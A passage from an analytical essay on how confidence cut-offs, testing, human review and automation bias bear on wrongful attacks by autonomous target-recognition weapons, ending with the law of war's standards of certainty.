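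A change in conditions can also push errors above the level a cut-off was set to allow, even if the classifier is no worse at separating right from wrong. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied car detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each detector combined four neural networks and rejected detections that were too uncertain. One threshold, selected in clear weather, was meant to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below 10%. The share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain.

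The area under the ROC curve rose slightly in the rain, from 0.84 to 0.86. But before any detections were rejected, 42% were wrong in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather. The wrong detections were also spread differently across the images. A buyer who looked only at the ROC curve would have missed both changes.

Patel and Jung also applied one detector's threshold to a second detector, which they had trained on data from a different sensor. The second detector separated right from wrong detections better than the first, but its uncertainty values were generally lower, so the same threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. An army that replaces a weapon's camera with a better one should therefore choose the cut-off again.

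### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar vehicles

An enemy can respond to the weapon by camouflaging its guns, which lowers their scores. In the running example, suppose camouflage reduces the guns' mean score from 3 to 2. At a cut-off of 3, the weapon then finds 16% of the guns instead of 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would let it find half of them again, but would raise the expected number of false positives among 990 non-targets from 1.3 to about 22.

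A decoy is a non-target made to resemble a target. Tests on ordinary vehicles don't show how often a weapon will attack decoys, because the enemy chooses what the decoys look like. Suppose an area contains 10 guns, 990 ordinary non-targets and 10 decoys that score like guns. At a cut-off of 3, the weapon matches on average 5 guns, 1.3 ordinary non-targets and 5 decoys. The decoys reduce precision from 79% to 44%. Raising the cut-off does not help against these decoys, because it excludes guns at the same rate.

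An attack on an empty decoy mainly wastes a munition, but it becomes much more serious if people live next to it.

Civilian objects can resemble targets by chance. Radar engineers call these objects confusers. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) distinguishes confusers that developers include in training from those they hold back to test whether the software can reject a type of vehicle it wasn't trained on. Developers can add computer-generated images to the training data, but these differ from real radar images, and nobody can include every type of object the software might encounter.

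Shaya's results suggest that a nearly complete library can make this worse. The network correctly identified 22.4% of vehicles when it had no training images of any type within 45 degrees of the test angle. The rate was 9.0% for vehicle types that lacked such images when most other types had them. The network mostly labeled these vehicles as types it had been trained on at that angle. A weapon trained on many kinds of gun but no excavators might similarly classify an excavator as a gun.

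### A correct match that is not a lawful target

The software may correctly recognise a soldier who is wounded and can no longer fight. A test whose images are labelled only "soldier" would count this as a success, but attacking that soldier would be wrongful even if the score were perfectly calibrated and the terrain familiar.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) say testers should ask whether a weapon that recognises people can tell that a person is wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of action, whether it can assess the person's surroundings, and whether it still works if people change their appearance or behaviour, or use decoys. They also warn that a dataset without enough detail limits what testers can find out, while a more detailed one takes more time and money to build.

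The cut-off cannot separate crews that have surrendered from those still fighting if surrender does not affect the score. If a tenth of the guns in an area belong to crews that have surrendered, precision in the example falls from 79% to 71% at a cut-off of 3. At higher cut-offs, a tenth of the matched guns would still belong to those crews. The weapon would need another sensor or a person to recognise the surrender, or its users would have to keep it away from places where surrender is likely.

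### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a cut-off that keeps an average error rate below a set limit. It does not require scores to be calibrated or to follow a normal curve.

Suppose developers have the scores of 999 non-targets that they did not use in training, and they want at most 1% of future non-targets to reach the cut-off. If k is the number of these non-targets at or above a cut-off and n is their total number, the method chooses the lowest cut-off for which

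(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1%

Here k can be at most 9, so the developers set the cut-off just above the tenth-highest score. This works because, if the next non-target comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten.

The same idea can limit missed targets. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses it to control the share of fires that a camera alarm misses. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends it to image detectors, which can also get boxes and class labels wrong. When Taylor and colleagues repeated this work on a standard collection of photographs, the overall error stayed within its limit in all four full runs.

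The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the next case is as likely as any other to have appeared anywhere in the sample. Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They chose a cut-off on clear days so that the detector would miss, on average, at most 20% of the objects in each image. At night, it missed 28% to 36%. Choosing separate cut-offs for night-time conditions brought misses back below 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. For a weapon, the limit would more likely apply to false positives, and a stricter cut-off at night would instead increase missed targets.

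To use separate cut-offs, the system must also identify the conditions it is operating in. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably recognise fog from the camera alone. For 11% to 18% of objects, the detector produced no matching box even at the lowest score, so no cut-off could recover them.

Statisticians have worked on error-rate guarantees for changing conditions. In one result, the guaranteed limit loosens in proportion to how much the new data differ from the old, but users in the field rarely know that difference. According to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), the available guarantees generally hold only in the long run or in a weakened form.

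Exchangeability is a particularly weak assumption in war. Bad weather can last for the whole of a short operation, so a test sample drawn from a year of weather may not represent any day of it. Fleeing civilians drive tractors and lorries on roads that had none before. The enemy also responds to effective attacks by changing how its vehicles look and move, which can make the weapon's test data obsolete.

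Even when test and field data are exchangeable, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A weapon can meet a 1% limit and still mistake half the excavators it encounters for targets, if excavators are rare enough.

### How many clean encounters prove a low error rate

At a cut-off of 3, the classifier in the running example has a false positive rate of 0.135%, but that figure comes from an invented curve. For a real weapon, someone would have to demonstrate the rate.

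If the true rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n independent encounters with non-targets is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n encounters without an error, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.135%, testers need about 2,200 clean encounters. Each error they observe makes the test longer:

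| False positives in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Encounters needed for a bound of 0.135% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,200 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 3,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 4,700 |

Stricter cut-offs need much larger tests. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed gun and 1% of objects are guns, the best cut-off is a score of 3.76. Fewer than one non-target in 10,000 would score above it, and demonstrating this would take a test of about 35,000 non-targets with no false positives.

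Conformal risk control would require only about 740 error-free encounters to set a limit of 0.135%. But that limit holds on average over many samples of test data, so with one particular sample the true rate may be well above it. The 2,200 encounters give 95% confidence that the tested weapon's true error rate is within the limit.

The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. A weapon that made no false matches in 300 encounters could still have a false positive rate of 1%, so neither its manufacturer nor its critics can prove whether it is safe. If the manufacturer has the burden of proof, the weapon stays out of use until it has been tested for longer. This can also exclude good weapons, because a weapon with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,200 encounters without an error.

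#### What counts as an independent encounter

Because a camera tends to repeat its errors, a drone that films one tractor for a minute collects hundreds of images but little more than one independent encounter. Patel and Jung used 6,019 lidar frames from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Their main evaluation included 240 comparisons, some with a second dataset. When they treated each frame as independent, they could decide in 168 comparisons whether a threshold met its limit, but when they counted recordings instead, they could decide in only five. They consider it necessary to count recordings.

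The test encounters must also include enough of the objects that the weapon is likely to mistake for a target. If 1% of the non-targets are school buses, 2,200 encounters include only 22 of them. Even if the weapon mistakes none of those 22 for a target, its true error rate on school buses might still be about one in eight.

Developers could shorten the test by fitting a curve to a few hundred scores and reading the false positive rate from its tail, where they have almost no data. This can be risky because the scores may not follow the assumed curve. The drone-sound detector's results, for example, did not fit a pair of normal curves.

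### Why a cut-off tuned on the test set looks better than it is

If a developer scores 1,000 non-targets and sets the cut-off just above the highest score, the test shows no false positives, but only because the developer chose the cut-off that way. Another non-target from the same source has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all 1,000. The expected false positive rate is therefore about 0.1%, and the weapon would wrongly identify about ten of every 10,000 non-targets as targets, on average.

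The rule of three does not apply to these 1,000 encounters, because it requires a cut-off that somebody fixed before looking at the results.

The same thing happens when developers compare many versions of the software. Suppose 20 versions all have an underlying false positive rate of 0.135%, and the developers test each on 2,000 non-targets. Any one version has about a 7% chance of producing no false positives in the test. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one produces none is about 75%. The developers might pick that version and report its perfect score, although it is no better than the others.

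The remedy is to hold back some data and test on them only once. Patel and Jung used 10% of their frames to list the possible thresholds, 45% to select one and 45% to test it. In an earlier paper, they had selected thresholds on all the frames, which left no separate data for testing. Shaya used each test set only once and did not randomly reassign images between the training and test sets, because near-identical views of a vehicle would then have appeared in both.

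### Errors that recur across a fleet

Two munitions with the same software, cut-off and view of an excavator will give it the same score, so if one misidentifies it, the other will too. With two human crews, one may recognise the excavator even if the other does not. Scharre mentions software errors, hacking and unexpected interactions with the surroundings as possible causes of simultaneous failures. He argues that testing can reduce the risk but not remove it, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in too many ways for anyone to check them all.

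Suppose an army launches 100 munitions a day, and each has a 1% chance of making a wrongful attack. On average, there will be one wrongful attack a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a day is less than one in a million. Now suppose instead that a particular kind of light causes all the errors. It occurs on one day in 100, and every munition makes a wrongful attack that day. The average is still one a day, but all 100 happen on the same day.

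Testing can easily miss a failure that depends on the light. A hundred test flights on one ordinary day would all succeed, and testers would learn little more from them about the dangerous light than from a single flight. Testers need to vary the days, places and seasons, and count how many of each they covered as well as the number of flights.

Using different software in different munitions helps only if the programs make different mistakes. Shaya compared two networks with different designs, one pretrained on photographs and the other on radar images. Both relied on the background in all three training runs, so programs that learn from the same images may share the same weakness. The network pretrained on radar images relied on the background more, even though its accuracy on complete images was about the same.

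One advantage of shared software is that developers can correct an error in every weapon at once, but somebody has to discover the error first. An army could send a few munitions and check what they hit before sending the rest.

### Test requirements and testing staff

US Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against an enemy that adapts. At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether such rules were keeping pace with the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He expected policy to change more often and to distinguish between levels of risk.

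The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent office for assessing whether new weapons work before they reach troops. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September. These figures come from a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, as described in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

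The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list because testing had finished or the programme had ended. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track procurement scheme. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such schemes to avoid legally required tests. They also reported gaps in expertise, particularly in electronic warfare.

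Hegseth defended the wider changes as a way to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A delay can lead to deaths if soldiers have to fight without a weapon that would have protected them. The GAO found a greater chance that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, though Military Times notes that the GAO did not identify a case where this had happened.

Some test requirements have also become easier to waive. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The strategy also calls for adopting the newest general-purpose AI models within 30 days of their release. The 30-day target mainly affects decision-support systems, but frequent updates are also a problem for weapons, because retraining a classifier can change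 its scores. After retraining, 2,200 clean encounters with the old version are no longer reliable evidence of the new version's error rate.

A second GAO report, from October 2026, looked at the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include testing and monitoring. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The office in charge of them had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

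Proposals for common standards exist among US allies too. Conn and colleagues wrote theirs for an international commission that the Dutch government set up, with British funding. They want developers to keep a record of every autonomous function in a weapon, with its known risks, the questions testers should answer and the limits operators need to know. The proposal does not bind any government or set an acceptable error rate.

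Testing can continue after a weapon enters service if someone records what it attacked. For a munition that destroys itself, someone has to inspect the site or watch from another aircraft. Taylor and colleagues estimate false alarms without this information by adding up the probability of error for each detection, but the estimate depends on calibration and will be too low if the software is overconfident. The GAO asked officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them at an early stage, whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Three did not know, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

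## What human approval adds after the machine's cut-off

If a weapon's test results may not hold in the field, its users can have a person check each match before an attack. In statistical terms, that person is a second classifier, who normally sees only the objects the software has already matched. The person also makes both kinds of error, approving some non-targets and rejecting some real targets.

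### Two classifiers in series

In the running example, the software examines 10 guns and 990 non-targets. At a cut-off of 2 it matches 8.4 guns and 22.5 non-targets on average, so precision is 27%. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 95% of those guns and rejects 80% of those non-targets. The weapon then attacks 8.0 guns and 4.5 non-targets, and precision rises to 64%. If a careless reviewer approves the same share of guns but rejects only 20% of the non-targets, the weapon attacks 18 non-targets and precision is 31%.

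A slightly stricter cut-off would achieve more than the careless reviewer does. At a cut-off of 2.16 and with no reviewer, the weapon also attacks 8.0 guns, but only 15 non-targets instead of 18. Raising the cut-off to 2.7 would match the careful reviewer's precision of 64%, but the weapon would find only 6.2 guns.

Tests of a reviewer's error rates should use objects that the software has matched. A reviewer who rejects nearly every car and cow may do much worse with tracked excavators, which the software does send on for review.

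#### Approval, veto and agreement

Some systems attack only if a person approves, while others attack unless a person stops them. The results are the same if the reviewer has time for every match. But if a careful reviewer gets through only half the matches before the weapon must act, the first kind of system won't attack the unreviewed half, while the second kind will.

| Arrangement | Guns attacked | Wrongful attacks | Precision |
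|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 8.4 | 22.5 | 27% |
| Careful reviewer checks every match | 8.0 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Reviewer checks half, and the weapon needs approval | 4.0 | 2.3 | 64% |
| Reviewer checks half, and can only veto | 8.2 | 13.5 | 38% |

When the reviewer runs out of time, a rule that requires approval lets guns escape, and a veto rule lets wrongful attacks through.

Users could also have the person classify every object without seeing the software's answer, and attack only when both classify it as a target. With the same error rates, the result is again 64%. The person has to examine 1,000 objects instead of 31, but the software's answer cannot sway their judgement.

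None of these arrangements recovers the 1.6 guns the software missed. To recover them, the person would need the power to order attacks on objects the software rejected. With the careful reviewer's error rates, this would catch 1.5 more guns but add 194 wrongful attacks, because nearly everything the software rejects is a non-target.

#### When the reviewer sees the same evidence

A reviewer who sees the same camera image the software used may mistake the same excavators for targets. If half of the 22.5 false matches are such look-alikes, and the reviewer approves all of them but rejects 80% of the rest, the weapon attacks 13.5 non-targets instead of 4.5, and precision is 37%. A reviewer who sees only a rectangle and a score has no separate evidence and can only follow the software or guess.

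Other evidence, such as a heat image or a report from troops nearby, helps a human reviewer more than the image the machine scored. The reviewer may also notice things in that image that the score does not reflect, such as a crew with its hands up.

### The ResQu model

Reviewers can be present without having much effect. Douer and Meyer built their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to measure how much of the outcome comes from the person. Applied to a weapon, it has four inputs:

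- the base rate of targets
- the software's d′, its ability to tell targets from non-targets
- the person's d′
- the relative value of correct and incorrect decisions about targets and non-targets.

In the model, the person has some evidence independent of the software's and knows how good the software is. A rational person then applies two cut-offs to their own evidence, a lower one for objects the software has matched and a higher one for objects it has rejected.

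The model measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the weapon attacks a share p of objects, the entropy is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when an attack is as likely as not. The person's share of responsibility is

H(attack, once the software's classification is known) / H(attack)

The share is 0% if the person always follows the software, because the software's classification then determines the outcome, and 100% if the person ignores it. In the running example, where the reviewer can only approve or reject matches, the careful reviewer's share is 31% and the careless reviewer's is 11%.

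Douer and Meyer's main result is that the person's share falls as the software improves relative to the person. The share is below 20% when the software's d′ is more than twice the person's, and close to zero when the software's d′ is more than three times the person's. When the two are equally good, the share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor.

The person's share also depends on whether they and the designers agree about how harmful each type of error is. When the software is three times as sensitive as the person, the share is below 10% if they agree, but rises to between 40% and 50% if their decision criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. A reviewer who considers wrongful attacks far worse than the designers did will overrule the software more often.

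Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person affects the outcome, and that someone who barely influenced an attack may still take the blame for it. Their model ignores time, so it treats approval and veto as equivalent, even though time made the difference between 64% and 38% in the table above. It also measures influence without regard to quality. A reviewer who decided each match by coin toss would have a share of 27%, more than twice the careless reviewer's, without improving precision.

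#### A laboratory test of the model

In the first experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students sorted rectangles, which represented factory items, into intact and defective by height. A red or green square showed how a classifier had labeled each item. The two kinds were hard to tell apart for half the students (d′ of 1) and easier for the other half (d′ of 2.3). Each student sorted 100 items with a poor classifier (d′ of 1) and 100 with a good one (d′ of 2.3).

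The students' measured shares were mostly close to the model's predictions. The large exception was the students with the harder task and the good classifier, whose share was 46% when the best possible use of the classifier would have given 12%. Together with the classifier they reached a d′ of 2.0, below the classifier's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the red and green squares. More human influence can therefore mean more errors, though students judging rectangles are weak evidence about soldiers judging vehicles.

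### How the cut-off sets the reviewer's workload

With a lower cut-off, the reviewer gets more matches, and a larger share of them are false. The table shows the case where the 1,000 objects in the running example arrive within an hour and one person reviews every match.

| Cut-off | Matches to review | Precision before review | Time for each match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75 | 12% | 48 seconds |
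| 2 | 31 | 27% | 1.9 minutes |
| 2.5 | 13 | 53% | 4.6 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 79% | 9.5 minutes |

If the 10 guns are among 10,000 objects, a cut-off of 2 produces 236 matches and leaves 15 seconds to review each, less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the danger for a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones. If software quickly lists targets to choose from, the pilot may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

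Users can shorten the review queue by sending a person only the cases in a band of scores where the software holds fire, but then nobody checks the software's most confident errors.

### How alarm precision changes people's habits

Reviewers also learn from experience how often the software is right. Alarm designers usually choose a low threshold to miss as little as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the resulting false alarms can make people slower to respond and less likely to respond at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

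Airport security offers some of the best evidence, because the participants do the job for a living and real threats are rare. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes an experiment in which 122 professional screeners looked for guns, knives and explosives in X-ray images of bags, while software put red frames around possible explosives. The experiment compared three versions of the software.

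| Version | Explosives that set off an alarm | Other bags that set off an alarm | Precision | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Sensitive, but active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, but they did not always follow the true ones. With the sensitive version, they ignored about half the true alarms for bare explosives, which look like harmless lumps of organic material. They dismissed most of the false alarms and followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random.

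The sensitive version's precision of 30% is close to the 27% in the running example. If a reviewer in the running example rejected half the real guns and 90% of the non-targets, the weapon would attack 4.2 guns and 2.3 non-targets. With no reviewer and a cut-off of 3, it would attack more guns (5) and fewer non-targets (1.3).

CASRA recommends that screeners be required to send every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search when precision is below 50%. This works at an airport because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to resolve. For a weapon, the equivalent would be to check every match with another sensor. Requiring reviewers to approve every match would eliminate the review.

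Other experiments have found a weaker link between precision and compliance. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warnings whether the system was more or less reliable, and the paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often even though false alarm rates differed.

#### Alarms in the wrong place

A red frame can also draw attention away from a weapon outside it. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 112 screeners searched 534 images for bombs, guns and knives, and the analysis included 99 of the screeners. The software found 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 7% of the other images. One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags that held a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third saw both kinds.

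Screeners missed more knives when the frame marked a different part of the bag. A frame around a suspected gun might similarly make a reviewer less likely to notice people beside it, though the experiment did not test that.

### Automation bias among soldiers and civilians

High precision risks automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more such errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a cut-off of 3 made the careful reviewer so trusting that they rejected only 20% of non-targets. Because few non-targets would reach the reviewer, the weapon would make 1.1 wrongful attacks, still fewer than with careful review at a cut-off of 2. However, it would attack 4.8 guns instead of 8.0.

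Kahn and colleagues compared automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with that in 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or younger and had some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

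When AI advice was wrong on the easier aircraft, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The younger public showed no such difference.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot establish this because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets' results may also not hold for experienced officers under fire. A little knowledge of AI may even do harm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the study of 9,000 adults that supplied the public sample, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more and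 levelled off among those who knew most.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

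When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They reversed themselves less often when they had first seen civilians rather than enemies, and when they felt sure of their first answer. The task was meant to make people unsure of their memory, and Holbrook and colleagues say it does not model real military targeting.

If the careful reviewer in the running example deferred to the software as often as these participants did, the reviewer would reject only 33% of the false matches, and precision would be 35%. If the reviewer deferred in 8% of disagreements, precision would be 57%.

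People's own accounts may not reveal how far a machine's recommendation sways them, because they may not notice it themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several distrusted it on moral questions. But the robot gave moral advice, which differs from identifying a target.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Having people record a first judgement before they see the software's answer is probably not enough, since participants in both experiments did this and some still switched to wrong answers.

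### How often people misidentify targets without help

Even a reviewer who never defers to the software will make mistakes. In Kahn and colleagues' practice rounds, which had clear pictures and no time limit, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. Members of the public did hardly better than guessing, at 52%.

The cadets' score of 77% on an even mix of friendly and hostile aircraft corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, if both kinds of error were equally common. The careful reviewer in the running example would need a d′ of 2.5, which would give a score of 89% on the same test. A reviewer as good as the cadets who still approved 95% of guns would reject about 43% of the false matches, and precision would be 39%. The software's d′ of 3 is twice the cadets', so such a reviewer's share of responsibility under the ResQu model would be around 20%. The comparison is rough, because the cadets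 judged drawings of aircraft and had little practice.

Records from real wars show what kinds of mistakes people make, but not how often they make them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) discusses an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties in operations by militaries that tried to follow the law, including those in Afghanistan. Commanders had knowingly accepted civilian deaths in some cases, but the vast majority of incidents came from human error. Attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. Some linked intelligence to the wrong person or place, and others mistook ordinary behaviour for a sign of hostile intent.

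The US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 involved several errors. The hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list. Devitt and colleagues add that an infrared sensor may not show the colour of a red cross or crescent, so a crew can look at the symbol without recognising it.

None of this gives a false positive rate, because nobody counted how often the same forces looked at civilians and correctly held fire.

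A second human opinion does not always help. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and identified them as Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type. The second pilot then flew past and reported seeing two helicopters, which the leader took as confirmation. This was not an independent check, because the second pilot had already heard the first identification.

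People can also overrule a correct machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Whether a machine need only beat the soldier

The legal scholars Kevin Jon Heller and Lena Trabucco argue that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they misjudge what they see. On this view, a weapon that carries out fewer wrongful attacks than real soldiers would spare civilians, even if it still carries out some. Douer and Meyer predict that future weapons will be better than people at telling combatants from non-combatants.

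The argument has merit, since forbidding a weapon doesn't help civilians if the soldiers who replace it make more mistakes. But a fair comparison is difficult, because testers need to compare the software and the soldiers at the same detection rate, in the same places, and with the same decoys and civilian vehicles.

A weapon with a lower error rate than a soldier can still cause more deaths. If its false positive rate is half the soldier's but it examines ten times as many objects, it will make five times as many wrongful attacks. Weapons that share software can also all repeat the same error.

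Autonomous software should often be compared with the same software sending its matches to a person for approval, rather than with a soldier working alone. In the running example, the software's 27% precision might beat an unaided soldier's, but the careful reviewer would raise it to 64%. Supporters of removing the reviewer would have to show that review adds too little, or that the delay does more harm than the errors it prevents. The delay may well do more harm when the target is an incoming missile, but it seldom will over a town.

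Devitt and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that software catches human mistakes. A person would choose the target, and the software would warn them if it detected a hospital, a red crescent or civilians. If the software can only stop attacks, its errors cannot directly cause a wrongful one, although false warnings would let some targets escape. The crew might still check less carefully because they expected a warning. Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure this kind of error, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

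## How sure the law of war requires an attacker to be

An attack has to be lawful whether a person or a program makes the last check. The law of war contains rules about doubt, but it does not express them as probabilities, and governments interpret them differently. Anyone who programs a cut-off therefore has to turn these rules into a number.

### The rules on doubt and verification

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

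- **Article 50(1):** if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
- **Article 52(3):** if there is doubt whether something normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is helping the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.
- **Article 57(2)(a)(i):** those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, which means something the law allows them to attack.

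The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the treaty, but the duty to verify is also customary law, as Sari notes, so it binds them too.

The presumption in Article 52(3) applies to doubt about how an object is used. If software cannot distinguish a self-propelled gun from an excavator, the doubt is about what the object is. For most classifier errors, the duty to verify therefore matters more than the presumption.

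#### What "feasible" means

In 1973 the ICRC offered governments two drafts of the verification rule. The first required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective, and the second required them to take all reasonable steps to do so. The British delegate objected that the first imposed an unrealistic absolute duty. The treaty conference settled on "everything feasible", meaning whatever is practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include the danger to troops who gather more information and competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft.

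A wrongful engagement therefore does not prove that anyone broke the rule. Attackers who killed a civilian may have acted lawfully if they did everything feasible to avoid it. Firing on mere suspicion may be unlawful even if the target turns out to be a gun. A lawyer looks at what the attackers did to avoid errors, which the error count in a test report does not measure.

If a munition has enough fuel to circle, a second look is usually feasible, and the law may then require one even if the first confidence score was above the cut-off.

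#### Before launch or at the moment of the match

Sari divides verification into four steps: attackers gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they assessed. For a munition that searches for self-propelled guns, people decide before launch that such guns are lawful targets. The munition then captures an image and selects a particular vehicle. The confidence cut-off is part of the second step, assessing reliability, because it sets how strong the evidence about that vehicle must be.

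The duty applies to the particular object. Sari points out that a person can know rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether an object the sensor detects is a launcher or a lorry. He concludes that users cannot fully meet the duty when they activate the weapon, because nobody yet knows which object it will find.

The ICRC says commanders must make sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. In the worked example, a munition that examines 990 non-targets at a cut-off of 3 has a 74% chance of matching at least one of them. A commander who launched it could hardly claim to have met this requirement. To do so, the commander would have to reduce the number of non-targets the munition would examine until a false match became very unlikely.

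On Sari's account, the commander can only begin the verification that the law requires, and the system's match completes it. If the cut-off is too low, verification is therefore legally inadequate even when the commander planned the mission carefully.

Attackers must also keep verifying a target until the attack begins. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit has moved elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require attackers to keep reassessing a target even after it is on an approved list. By the same reasoning, attackers using a weapon that loiters for hours should keep reassessing the intelligence about what is in the area, because the confidence cut-off depends on it.

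### National standards of certainty

Sari collects several states' interpretations of how much doubt rules out an attack. The table also includes the ICRC's influential but non-binding 1987 commentary on the Protocol.

| Source | When an attack may go ahead | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | It is "more likely than not" that the target is lawful | Above 50% |
| United Kingdom | There is no "substantial doubt" | No agreed number |
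| France and Spain | There is "reasonable certainty" | No agreed number |
| United States | The attacker honestly and genuinely believes it, on more than "mere speculation" | None |
| ICRC commentary | Attackers have sought more information about any doubt, even a slight one | 100%, if taken literally |

Only Norway's standard converts directly into a probability. Converting the British standard requires deciding how much doubt is substantial, and one lawyer might choose 20% and another 40%. "Reasonable certainty" sounds stricter than "more likely than not", but it could mean 80% or 95%.

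The American standard concerns a person's state of mind. Two officers can both honestly believe that a vehicle is a gun when one would put the chance at 60% and the other at 95%. The standard excludes mere speculation, which sets some minimum. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, for example, being a male of military age is not enough to justify an attack on someone. Because a classifier has no beliefs, its developers cannot program this standard and can only program a probability that an officer might accept as grounds for belief.

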